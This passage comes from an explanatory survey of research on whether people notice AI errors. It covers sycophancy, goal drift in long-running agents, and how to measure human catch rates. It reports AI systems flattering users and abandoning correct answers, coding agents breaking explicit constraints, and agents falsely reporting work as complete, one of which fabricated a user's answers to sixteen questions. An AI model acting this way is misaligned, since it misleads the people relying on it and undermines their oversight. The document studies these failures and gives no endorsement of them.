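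A much larger experiment measured instead whether people still want to use a tool after seeing its errors. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. One, three or five of the attempts were wrong, and the errors were on either the simplest diagrams or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents if it drew the right diagram.

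Average bids were 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. So people did respond to errors, but not by much. When the tool's success rate falls from 90 to 50 percent, the expected reward falls by 44 percent, but the bids fell by only 22 percent. (Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, which could justify lower bids in general but does not obviously explain the weak response.)

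The researchers had expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more, because such errors suggest that the tool is unpredictable. The average bid was 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. But participants lowered their general expectations of AI more after errors on easy diagrams. The experiment can't show whether people became better at catching mistakes, because they saw a summary of the tool's errors and did not have to find them. Someone could also become less willing to use a tool but check its work no more carefully when they do use it.

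Experiencing failures may make people more relaxed about them. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users to rate descriptions of 23 kinds of failure by AI agents. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who had not experienced it but thought it plausible. They were also more willing to keep delegating. The kinds of failure that users rated as more serious, such as bypassing a security control, tended to be rated harder to notice.

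These are opinions about written scenarios, and they have a built-in bias. People who say they have experienced a failure must have noticed it at least once, and any cases they missed could not affect their rating of how easy it is to notice.

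## When the error is agreement with the user

Readers can often check an assistant's answer against what they already believe and look again if the two conflict. This check fails when the assistant repeats the reader's own mistake. If a shop owner wrongly blames the season for her falling sales and the assistant agrees, the answer matches what she expected, so nothing prompts her to look again.

Agreement can also pass for a second opinion. Suppose a user is right about 70 percent of the beliefs she puts to an assistant, and that it agrees with 95 percent of her correct beliefs and 20 percent of her mistaken ones. (These numbers are invented.) When it agrees, the chance that she is right is

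(0.7 × 0.95) / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.20) = 92%.

If the assistant instead agrees with 80 percent of her mistaken beliefs, the chance is 73 percent, hardly more than the 70 percent she started with. The two assistants respond to her correct beliefs in the same way. To tell them apart, she would have to see how each responds to her mistaken beliefs, but she doesn't know which ones are mistaken.

### The forms it takes

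*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists studies that measured sycophancy as agreeing with false claims, endorsing what users did in personal conflicts, supporting their politics, or failing to question how they framed a situation. In 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues showed that models abandoned correct answers when users challenged them and gave warmer feedback on work that users said was their own.

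*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared the ordinary behaviour of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, with its behaviour when instructed to put accuracy first or to put agreement first.

| Form | Measure | No instructions | Accuracy first | Agreement first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giving way under pushback | Correct final answers after a user kept arguing for a wrong one | 59.6% | 81.9% | 8.7% |
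| Endorsing a premise | Replies that accepted the user's framing | 50.5% | 20.3% | 71.6% |
| Praising the user's work | Comparisons in which feedback was warmer after "I really like" this work | 94.7% | 65.2% | 90.4% |
| Taking the user's side | Conflicts in which the model cleared both parties when each told the story | 24.6% | 19.4% | 62.7% |

On exam questions with no user opinion attached, all the versions scored between 53 and 55 percent. The instructions therefore changed how the model handled disagreement without affecting its general knowledge. The forms of agreement also vary separately. With no instructions, the model praised work the user liked as readily as it did when instructed to agree, but it kept far more of its correct answers.

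Giving way under pushback is especially harmful because people often check an answer by asking "are you sure?" If an assistant backs down whenever a user objects, it abandons right answers as well as wrong ones, so the user can't tell from the reversal whether the original answer was right.

Figures from real use are lower. Anthropic sampled a million conversations with its assistant Claude from March and April 2026 and selected those in which people sought personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9 percent of these, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026), but in 25 percent of those about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. After Anthropic changed its training data, Claude Opus 4.7 had half the rate of Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. The classifier checked, among other things, whether Claude was willing to push back and whether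 its praise was in proportion to merit. Like Claude, it had only the user's account of a quarrel, so it could not detect when Claude had accepted a misleading story. Neither set of figures covers the strongest models of late 2026.

### Debugging with an agreeable partner

Testing whether sycophancy makes people do worse requires a task with a measurable result. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning to repair two faulty programs. Each program trained a model to sort data into two classes and contained four deliberately planted errors. The students wrote down what they thought was wrong, then had 10 to 15 minutes to work on each program with a chatbot. The chatbot endorsed their misconceptions on one program and usually corrected them on the other.

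The students did much worse with the agreeable chatbot than with the corrective one. On average they achieved 5 percent of the possible improvement with the agreeable chatbot, which was not significantly different from none, and 49 percent with the corrective one. They brought misconceptions to both chatbots about equally often and relied on both about equally. But following unhelpful advice took up 47 percent of their work with the agreeable chatbot and 3 percent with the corrective one.

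When asked afterwards to compare the chatbots, only seven of the 24 students described a difference related to agreement. Five mentioned something else, such as formatting or depth of explanation, and 12 had noticed no difference. The students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, though a study this small could miss a modest difference.

The students had some sense that the work had gone badly. The programs displayed their own performance figures, and students rated the result as less improved after using the agreeable chatbot. But some who noticed a difference attributed it to their own prompting. One thought their questions had been uninformed, and another had not expected the chatbot to offer alternatives without being asked. So users may not suspect the assistant even when a failure is visible, if they can blame themselves instead.

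One student made the opposite mistake. The student told the corrective chatbot that the model could not be *overfitting* (matching its training data too closely to work on new data), and the chatbot correctly replied that it was. The student ignored the suggested fix and later rated the chatbot unreliable because it had disagreed, a false alarm in Suchman's sense.

The gap between 5 and 49 percent probably overstates what people lose with ordinary assistants. For both chatbots, a separate model with access to the solutions identified the students' misconceptions, and few assistants have such help. The researchers also instructed the agreeable chatbot to agree. In pilot trials, the two chatbots behaved similarly when people asked open questions, such as what was wrong with the code, because these revealed little of what the person believed. A user might therefore get a more independent answer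 by asking an open question before offering her own theory.

### Quarrels with other people

Personal conflicts have no answer key. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, began by comparing 11 language models with human advisers. On general requests for advice, people approved of what the person had done or proposed in 39 percent of the replies that took a clear side. The models' average was 48 points higher. (The widely quoted figure that AI affirms users "49% more often" appears to be an average of percentage-point gaps like this one. On these requests, the models' rate was more than double the human rate.)

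The models also cleared the poster in 51 percent of 2,000 Reddit forum cases in which users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. This is weaker evidence of sycophancy, because a model choosing at random would have cleared half of them. GPT-5.4-mini cleared both sides in 24.6 percent of conflicts, but a model judging each side independently at random would do so a quarter of the time. That rate rose to 62.7 percent when the model was instructed to agree, which is harder to explain by poor judgement.

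Three experiments with 2,405 people tested what such approval does. In the most realistic one, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with GPT-4o over eight rounds. The model had hidden instructions to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified. People who received approval rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right on a seven-point scale, and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the other two experiments, where participants imagined being someone the Reddit users had condemned. They felt 2.04 and 1.53 points more in the right after an approving reply.

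Most participants do not seem to have recognised the approval as flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in the preprint of the same name, reported that participants used words such as "objective" and "fair" about as often for the approving AI as for the disapproving one. In the live conversations, they also rated the approving AI's responses 9 percent higher in quality and were 13 percent more inclined to use it again.

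It is less certain whether they did worse. The forum's verdict provided a standard for the imagined conflicts, but nobody knew who had been right in the real ones, so the live experiment shows that the AI changed people's judgement but not that it made their judgement less accurate. There was also no neutral AI for comparison. Half of the participants talked to a model that condemned what they had done, and some of the difference may come from people who felt guiltier than they should have. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral version because people often took neutral replies as approval, which suggests that an assistant can endorse a user without flattering them.

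One of the experiments also varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written the reply. They trusted the supposed AI less, but its approval influenced their judgement of the conflict just as much.

### Politics and one-sided facts

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, by Steve Rathje and colleagues, reports three experiments on political conversations with chatbots, involving 3,285 people. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The chatbot affirmed one group's views on gun control, questioned another's, and had no special instructions for a third, while a control group talked with it about cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and three other topics.

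After talking to an affirming chatbot, people held more extreme opinions and were more certain of them. They also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. They preferred the affirming chatbots and considered them unbiased, but considered the disagreeing ones highly biased. The debugging student likewise saw bias in the correct diagnosis. The experiments don't show that anyone's political views became less accurate, though, because a more extreme opinion may be right or wrong.

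The third experiment, with 1,183 people and models from three companies, tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some chatbots supplied facts about the topic, while others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts were mainly responsible for the change in attitudes, and validation for people's enjoyment. A user who tells her assistant to skip the compliments may therefore remove the validation she can recognise but still get the one-sided facts that affect her opinion. Checking the facts one by one might not help either, because each could be true and the error would lie in what the assistant left out.

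### How approval becomes training

People tend to give agreeable assistants better ratings. Naveed and Fain tested versions of GPT-5.4-mini that differed in their instructions. They had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one version, and another 198 each use one for feedback on emails they had written. In the discussions, people rated the accuracy-first version 3.66 out of 5 for respect and the agreement-first version 4.47. They found the accuracy-first version less satisfying than any other, and trusted it less than the model without instructions. The emails turned out equally good whichever version gave the feedback. The instructions changed the model's warmth as well as its agreement, so people may have objected to its manner more than to its disagreement.

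The unmodified model was rated as highly as the deliberately sycophantic versions. Lee (2026), in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, reports a similar finding by Braden Hall and William Hart from a study in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. People enjoyed the validating chatbot more but felt they had learned more from the challenging one. A popular chatbot with its ordinary settings had much the same effects as the validating one.

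Developers use ratings like these in *reinforcement learning*. The model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Sharma and colleagues found that human preference data can favour a response that matches the user's views even when it is no more truthful. This can happen even if raters value truth over flattery. A user who clicks "thumbs up" is grading an answer to her own question, and if the answer repeats her mistaken belief, it will look correct to her both when she reads it and when she rates it.

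### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has published two accounts of an update that made GPT‑4o noticeably more sycophantic. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which appeared within days, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025, explained that the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

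OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, including those of the model's behaviour, and the small number of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt "slightly off", but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the update.

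The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, had convinced the company that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The model had been flattering people, and also validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging them to act impulsively.

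OpenAI recognised overt sycophancy within three days of release, after its tests had missed it. Most users may still not have noticed. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, so complaints from even a tiny fraction of them would have been hard to overlook. OpenAI did not publish how many people complained, but the favourable A/B test suggests that many others were content.

The episode is also poor evidence that people would notice a milder form. Regular users knew how ChatGPT normally sounded, and the update changed that abruptly. An assistant that has always been a little too agreeable gives its users no such contrast. For their study of imagined conflicts, Cheng and colleagues took the approving replies from a version of GPT-4o dated November 2024, five months before the update. Those replies sided with people whom the forum's users had condemned, and participants thought they were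 better than the replies that took the forum's side.

### Who sees through flattery

Some users do notice sycophancy and distrust it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that ChatGPT users watched for flattering words, compared answers from different assistants and looked for inconsistent responses. Some then gave the assistant a different persona, and others switched to a competing assistant. Because these findings describe what people do once they suspect sycophancy, they can't establish how many users never suspect it.

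In the interviews for *Invisible Saboteurs*, 12 of the 24 students recalled chatbots that had contradicted themselves to keep agreeing with the user. Three treated an upbeat, agreeable tone as a warning that the content might be wrong, and one of them said they would "rather have the chatbot be rude". Yet that same student blamed their own questions for the poor results they got with the agreeable chatbot. Bo and colleagues had designed that chatbot to endorse misconceptions without excessive praise, so a student looking for flattery would have found little. Another student pointed out that wrong information is easy to spot for someone who knows the field well, but admitted they couldn't do so in the experiment.

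A few of the ChatGPT users had a test that does not depend on tone. They gave the assistant an argument they knew was flawed and checked whether it objected. This seeded error works because the user knows the argument is wrong, so she can see how the assistant responds to her mistakes. A single trial proves little, however, and an assistant that rejects an obvious fallacy may still accept a subtler one that she believes.

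## Gradual departure from the task and false reports of success

Users can miss goal drift much as they miss sycophancy. The agent's latest work may no longer match the original request, but it still fits what the user saw a few minutes ago.

Before each step, the language model behind an agent reads its *context*, a running record of the instructions, the conversation and the agent's earlier actions. The original request becomes a smaller part of this record as the work goes on. When the record gets too long, many agents replace the older parts with a summary, which is called *compaction*. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long-running agents, warns that compaction can silently erase safety constraints, because a summary meant to keep what the task needs can leave out a rule that hasn't come up again. A model's defaults, the habits it has from training, can also override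 a constraint that is still in the record.

### A constraint lost in four steps

In the earlier invented example, a client asked an agent to shorten a financial report using only audited figures. The constraint might disappear as follows.

| Step | Client's request | Agent's work | Compared with the previous step | Compared with the first request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shorten the report, using only audited figures | Cuts the text and leaves a blank where one region has no audited sales | | Follows it |
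| 2 | Tidy up the sales table | Fills the blank from internal accounts and marks the figure "unaudited" | One labelled addition | Breaks the constraint openly |
| 3 | Turn the table into a chart | Plots every figure but drops the label | Same figures, new format | Breaks it with no outward sign |
| 4 | Add a comparison with competitors | Takes competitors' sales from press releases | A few more figures in the same style | Breaks it again |

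Sales tables rarely have blanks, so filling in a blank is a plausible default. If the client compares the chart with the table, every number matches. She could find the error by comparing step 4 with her request in step 1, but the assistant did what she had just asked at each step, so she has little reason to look back. The label in step 2 was her best chance to notice the error. Once it is gone, she may discover the trouble too late to tell where it began, like a user on Suchman's garden path.

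*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes drift as hard to detect because it "emerges gradually from locally plausible actions". A check at the end can still find it, but by then the agent may have done a lot of work that someone must redo.

### Managing a fund under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured drift by having four language models manage a simulated investment fund. The instructions gave each agent a goal, such as minimising the emissions of the companies in its portfolio. The agent traded every simulated quarter, while news articles and emails from stakeholders nudged it towards a competing goal, such as profit, without ever ordering it to switch. The researchers calculated

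drift = φ₀ − φ₁,

where φ is the share of the available money that the agent invested in stocks that fit its goal, φ₀ without the nudges and φ₁ with them. A negative result counts as zero. An agent that invests 80 percent of its money in line with the goal when nobody interferes, and 60 percent under pressure, scores 0.2.

When the instructions only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents with the emissions goal and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents with the profit goal. Drift fell significantly in every model when stronger instructions told the agent that this was its only goal and that it should ignore the other one.

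Even with the stronger instructions, most of the agents had trouble changing course in another test, which required them to pursue profit temporarily and then return to cutting emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the switch almost perfectly after 64 quarters of seeking profit, or more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). The other three drifted more the longer they had pursued profit. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought the right new stocks but increasingly failed to sell the wrong old ones, so a client who reviewed only its purchases would have found little to question.

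To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with one long, meaningless message of the same length. Drift was mostly much lower, so distance from the instructions could not explain it. When they replaced the agent's earlier replies with random text, drift grew with the number of such replies. They concluded that the models were continuing the pattern in their context, although most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant. If they are right, models follow a constraint less over time mainly because examples of ignoring it accumulate. In the invented case, the unlabelled chart would itself make the press-release figures more likely.

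Newer models resist pressure better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and all except the older GPT-4o mini kept to the goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. But when the newer models took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, several continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently across the experiments. Some models identified the correct goal but still failed to carry it out, for example by investing new money correctly while keeping the wrong stocks. Unclear instructions caused part of this problem, since GPT-5-mini followed the goal reliably only when told explicitly that the budget included stocks it already held.

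*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) found that coding agents broke more of their instructions over time when comments or other material in their environment appealed to a competing value such as security. The number of steps had a much less consistent effect, so it may matter less than what the agents encounter during those steps.

In *3D GameDev Arena* (2026), a November test of current agents, each agent spent hours building a browser game, making around a thousand calls to the model and compacting its context several times. All of them kept working toward the goal. On large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol's adherence to its initial plan fell from 100 to 91.4 percent in the last quarter of the work, but nearly all the unplanned work still served the goal, and it typically covered additions approved after the agent wrote the plan. When agents went wrong, they left the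 plan or broke a rule about how to work. A client who asks an agent to shorten a report today should probably worry more that it will use figures it isn't allowed to use than that it will stray from the task.

### Requirements that arrive one at a time

Users rarely state everything they want at the start. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, split instructions into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour and needs 60. An assistant that answers at this point will say three hours. The last piece is that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, which leaves Jay with 12 an hour, so the correct answer is five hours.

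Across 15 models and six kinds of task, average scores were 39 percent lower when models received an instruction in parts over several turns than when they received it all at once. Their best runs were only 16 percent worse, but the gap between their best and worst runs more than doubled. The models tended to answer too early, fill in missing details with assumptions, and then rely on their own earlier answers.

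Repeating the requirements helped, but not as much as starting again. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 59.1 out of 100 when the requirements arrived one by one, and 76.6 when the user also repeated them all in a final message. It averaged 90.9 when it got the same requirements in a single message at the start of a conversation. Most of the remaining gap of 14 points must come from the earlier conversation, since the final message contained the same information. A user who suspects a conversation has gone wrong may therefore do better to start a new one.

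*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes these losses to misunderstanding between user and model rather than a lack of ability. *Found in Conversation* (2026) supports the idea that they can be fixed, because training small open models on their own answers to complete instructions largely eliminated them. The losses were still large in stronger systems in June 2026. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), a test of coding agents, the strongest models solved only about half as many tasks when a simulated user revealed the requirements gradually.

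Errors can also build up without any conversation. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, gave models pairs of edits that should cancel out, such as splitting an accounting ledger by category and then merging it again. Each edit ran in a separate session, so the models saw no earlier conversation. The table gives the average similarity to the original document, where 100 means no damage.

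| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |

GPT-5.4's score never fell by more than 5.7 points in one pair of edits, and it fell by only 0.6 in the last pair, but the total loss was 28.5 points. Someone who compared each version only with the one before would see only a little of the damage at a time. Python code was an exception, and 17 of the 19 models preserved it without loss. The models edited without tools in the main experiment, and newer ones presumably do better, so the percentages are less useful now than the pattern.

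### What developers object to

In simulations, researchers know the goal, so they can measure drift exactly. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyses 20,574 real coding sessions from 1,639 public software projects, recorded between September 2024 and April 2026. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to search the logs for episodes in which an agent departed from what the developer had said or meant and the developer corrected it or objected. A second pass rejected 46 percent of the candidates for lack of evidence, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts judged 93 percent of a sample of 200 to be genuine.

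| What went wrong | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit constraint | 38.33% | Expanded a minimal database change into a full migration |
| It misread the developer's intent | 26.95% | Built endless scrolling when the developer wanted separate pages |
| It misreported its own work | 22.58% | Declared a feature complete that failed when the developer used it |
| It wrote faulty code | 17.82% | Added a test that expected the wrong year |
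| It misdiagnosed the project | 11.56% | Blamed old settings for errors in the current code |
| It did more than the developer asked | 10.20% | Changed the slide format when asked why one slide was landscape |
| It issued a malformed command | 2.87% | Used a separator that the command line did not accept |

The shares total more than 100 percent because an episode can belong to several categories. Broken constraints appeared in 49.49 percent of episodes in command-line sessions, where developers tend to delegate broader tasks, and 32.26 percent in code editors.

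Few of these episodes clearly involved gradual forgetting. Tang and colleagues attributed 4.30 percent to lost context and 2.44 percent to defaults that overrode a constraint. The largest category, at 36.49 percent, was failure to follow a clear instruction for no more specific reason, which may include some gradual forgetting. Tang and colleagues could not determine the cause in another 26.85 percent. The model's labels for causes matched the experts' in only 72 percent of a sample, so the percentages for the small categories are rough.

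In 90.50 percent of episodes, the only harm was that the developer wasted effort and trusted the agent less. Eleven episodes did damage that was hard to reverse. In one of them, the agent's changes to a login system destroyed user data, and its next changes would have deleted the accounts again.

Only 9.33 percent of episodes had a resolution visible in the log. Of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected in 91.49 percent, the developer took over in 5.52 percent, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99 percent. The last figure probably understates how often agents correct themselves. The study included an episode only if the developer had pushed back, so it would usually miss a mistake that an agent fixed before anyone complained. Many of the episodes without a visible resolution may have ended well, because developers are more likely to report a failure than to confirm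 a success.

The agent corrected itself much more often after malformed commands, in 20.21 percent of the cases with a visible resolution. The paper describes this figure as a share of all such episodes, but its totals include only about 45 self-corrections of any kind, too few for that description to be right. The command line usually responds to a malformed command with an error message, so both the agent and the developer could see these failures.

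### Fewer errors or fewer objections

The number of episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Like the drop in interventions among Anthropic's own staff, this could mean that agents made fewer errors or that people noticed and mentioned fewer of them. Suppose an agent makes 20 errors in 100 turns and the developer objects to half of them, so the log contains 10 objections. That number would fall to 6 if the agent made only 12 errors and the developer still objected to half, or if the agent still made 20 and the developer objected to only 30 percent.

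Both explanations are plausible, since models improved a lot in this period and experienced users tend to approve fewer actions one by one. A third is that command-line sessions became more common, and these had 0.051 episodes per user turn, compared with 0.132 in code editors. The logs also omit errors that developers repaired themselves without comment, which is easy to do in an editor.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) counted objections more broadly. Its collection had grown to almost 18,000 sessions by September 2026, and the first release supplied more than a quarter of Tang and colleagues' sessions. Users of Claude Code interrupted the agent in 4.5 percent of turns and objected after it had finished in another 45.7 percent. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3 percent of turns.

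These figures are far higher than 0.051 episodes per turn, even though most of the command-line sessions in the smaller count came from the same collection. Baumann and colleagues counted any correction, including one that supplied information the agent had never had. Tang and colleagues required evidence that the agent had departed from the request, and could treat several objections as one episode. So the finding that users push back in half of all turns does not measure how often they catch errors.

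The amount of code developers keep also indicates how much they accept. About 59.4 percent of agent-written code survived into *commits*, the changes that developers save to a project. The figure was 44.3 percent in the April release, but the number of projects has since more than tripled, so the increase may not be a real improvement. The 59.4 percent figure is also probably too high, because the collection omits sessions whose output the developer abandoned entirely.

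In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all of the committed code, 65.0 percent of its output survived, compared with 55.9 percent where developer and agent shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues note that this could mean better code or less scrutiny. Their security scan suggests less scrutiny, because it found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 committed lines when the agent wrote nearly everything and 0.15 when the two shared the work. The projects may have differed in other ways, and a scanner can be wrong. But developers pushed back about equally often in both kinds of session, which would make sense if they objected to problems they could see in the running program and missed security flaws that did not affect how it ran.

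### When the agent's report is false

As the episodes that Tang and colleagues found became less frequent, broken constraints and false self-reports made up a growing share of them, and faulty code made up a shrinking share. The evidence is weaker for false self-reports, whose share did not rise significantly within editor or command-line sessions alone. A larger share of a smaller total can still mean fewer false reports.

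Even so, the mix matters because many users check the agent's report instead of its work. A failed test is a visible failure to anyone who reads the test results, but a silent error to a user who reads only a summary that omits it. The user may then build on the faulty work or stop checking. Tang and colleagues suggest that training rewards working code and apparent completion more readily than honest reporting, which is harder to measure.

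Asking the agent to check again may only produce another false report. In one session, a developer asked for an item-by-item review to confirm that a task was complete and working. The agent replied that all ten parts were in place, but when the developer tried the feature, it failed because the database lacked a column. In 27.56 percent of false reports, the agent had also broken a constraint and reported that it had met the developer's condition. The client with the financial report might likewise ask whether every figure is audited and be wrongly assured that it is.

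Tang and colleagues could count a false report only if the developer objected to it. The research group Transluce avoided this limit in *measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* by having a language model compare agents' claims with the evidence in the session logs. A report counted as *overselling* if it would lead a reasonable user to believe that the work was better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence supported. A second model challenged the cases that the first had judged severe.

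Transluce found severe overselling in 1.8 percent of SWE-chat sessions. The 22.58 percent figure includes milder cases and is a share of episodes that developers had already objected to, so the two are not comparable. In one borderline case that did not count as severe, the agent listed the appearance of a link on a web page under "Verified working", although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. The user could check that claim by glancing at the page.

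AI agents may oversell their work more often when it is harder to check, though this is based on one person's experience. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a heavy user of agents reports seeing overselling often and thinks that giving agents difficult tasks with hard-to-check results makes it both more frequent and more visible.

In one of the severe cases, an agent had to interview the user about a software project and record the answers for other agents to follow. The question tool was broken, and all sixteen questions came back with empty answers. The agent made up an answer to each one, saved them as the user's decisions, and presented a summary. The user was confused, because nobody had asked them anything, and asked where the answers had come from. The other agents would have had no such reason to doubt the answers, since their instructions were to treat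 the recorded decisions as final.

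## How to measure whether users notice errors

Researchers often judge an AI assistant by how many questions people answer correctly with its help. This accuracy can rise even as people catch fewer of the assistant's errors, because gains on the questions it gets right can outweigh losses on the ones it gets wrong.

### Accuracy when the AI is right and when it is wrong

Let *a* be the share of questions the AI gets right. Let *q*₀ be people's accuracy on the questions it gets wrong, and *q*₁ their accuracy on those it gets right. Then

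overall accuracy = (1 − *a*) × *q*₀ + *a* × *q*₁.

If people have seen the AI's answer, *q*₀ is a strict catch rate, because it counts only the errors they correct, not those they merely suspect. On yes-or-no questions, 1 − *q*₁ is the false-alarm rate.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. GPT-5.1 advised them, and the researchers chose the cars so that its advice was correct for 75 percent of them. Some people saw only its verdict, while others also saw its separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications, with explanations.

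| What people saw | Accuracy when AI was wrong (*q*₀) | Accuracy when AI was right (*q*₁) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict | 43.8% | 67.8% | 61.8% |
| Separate verdicts and explanations as well | 35.4% | 77.4% | 66.9% |

The fuller display raised overall accuracy by 5 points, but people corrected fewer errors. They had mostly become more willing to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. Their sensitivity (*d*′), calculated from these percentages, was low in both groups, at about 0.3 and 0.4. (The experiment had four groups, and their catch rates did not differ significantly. When the researchers pooled the groups, showing separate verdicts did lower the catch rate significantly, from 41.9 to 35.8 percent.)

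Someone who accepted every verdict would have scored 75 percent, better than either group, with a catch rate of zero. That is a good policy for someone who only wants as many right answers as possible, but useless for someone whose job is to stop the AI's mistakes.

### Two kinds of help

The same thing happened on a larger scale in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should refuse a task. For each question, three people answered alone, three answered with one kind of help, and three answered with another. The most common answer in each group of three counted as the group's answer.

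In *Top-N assistance*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered up to three possible answers, each with a short rationale. The answers appeared in random order and without the model's confidence, to make people less likely to defer to its top choice. In *iterative subtask delegation*, Gemini 3 Flash split the question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about, and left the rest to the person. It then split unresolved parts further or combined the answers into a final response for the person to review.

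The table compares each kind of help with people working alone. (The values of *q*₁ and Gemini's accuracy of 63.4 percent follow from the published figures.)

| AI for comparison | Help | *q*₀ | *q*₁ | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet, 65.3% accurate | None | 36.7% | 76.2% | 62.5% |
| Sonnet, 65.3% accurate | Top-N | 20.6% | 83.5% | 61.7% |
| Gemini, 63.4% accurate | None | 36.2% | 77.7% | 62.5% |
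| Gemini, 63.4% accurate | Subtasks | 21.8% | 89.2% | 64.5% |

Top-N barely changed people's overall accuracy, and subtasks raised it slightly. But on the questions the model got wrong, people gave 44 percent fewer correct answers with Top-N than without help, and about 40 percent fewer with subtasks.

People often failed to choose the right answer even when it was shown to them. On the deception questions, when Sonnet's top suggestion was wrong but another was right, people who chose a suggestion picked the right one only 11 percent of the time. With subtask delegation, Gemini filled in 96 percent of the subtasks on questions about cultural knowledge, so people mainly reviewed its answers.

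The averages also combine very different tasks. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when to treat groups of people differently. Top-N lowered accuracy by 26.3 points on factual questions that needed a web search, probably in part because the assistant making the suggestions could not search. On detailed plans that a household robot should have refused, accuracy fell from 89.7 percent to 81.2 percent with Top-N and to 84.9 percent with subtasks, while accuracy on safe plans rose.

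Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons don't establish that the help caused the differences. They collected each condition in a separate online study, and their records don't show that they assigned people at random. Only 11 people supplied all the unaided judgements about the household robot, compared with 43 for the subtask version. *q*₀ is also not exactly a catch rate here, because people working alone never saw the AI's answer, and the suggestions people did see could differ from the answers the researchers used for comparison.

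Two data-handling problems also nearly distorted the results, but the researchers corrected both before publishing. Older data had given the unaided condition about seven answers per factual question instead of three, and a vote among more answers is more accurate. On the cultural questions, the program that read the answers had discarded 25.8 percent of the unaided ones because of their formatting, but almost none from the subtask condition.

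### Why a person can be a better check than a second model

A checker is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the AI it is checking. Shi and colleagues measured this with a correlation that is 1 if two sources are right and wrong on the same questions and 0 if their errors are unrelated. The correlation was 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini, and about 0.41 between a model and people working alone. If someone could always tell which of two sources was right, combining a model with people would give 78 to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 74.9 percent for the two models together.

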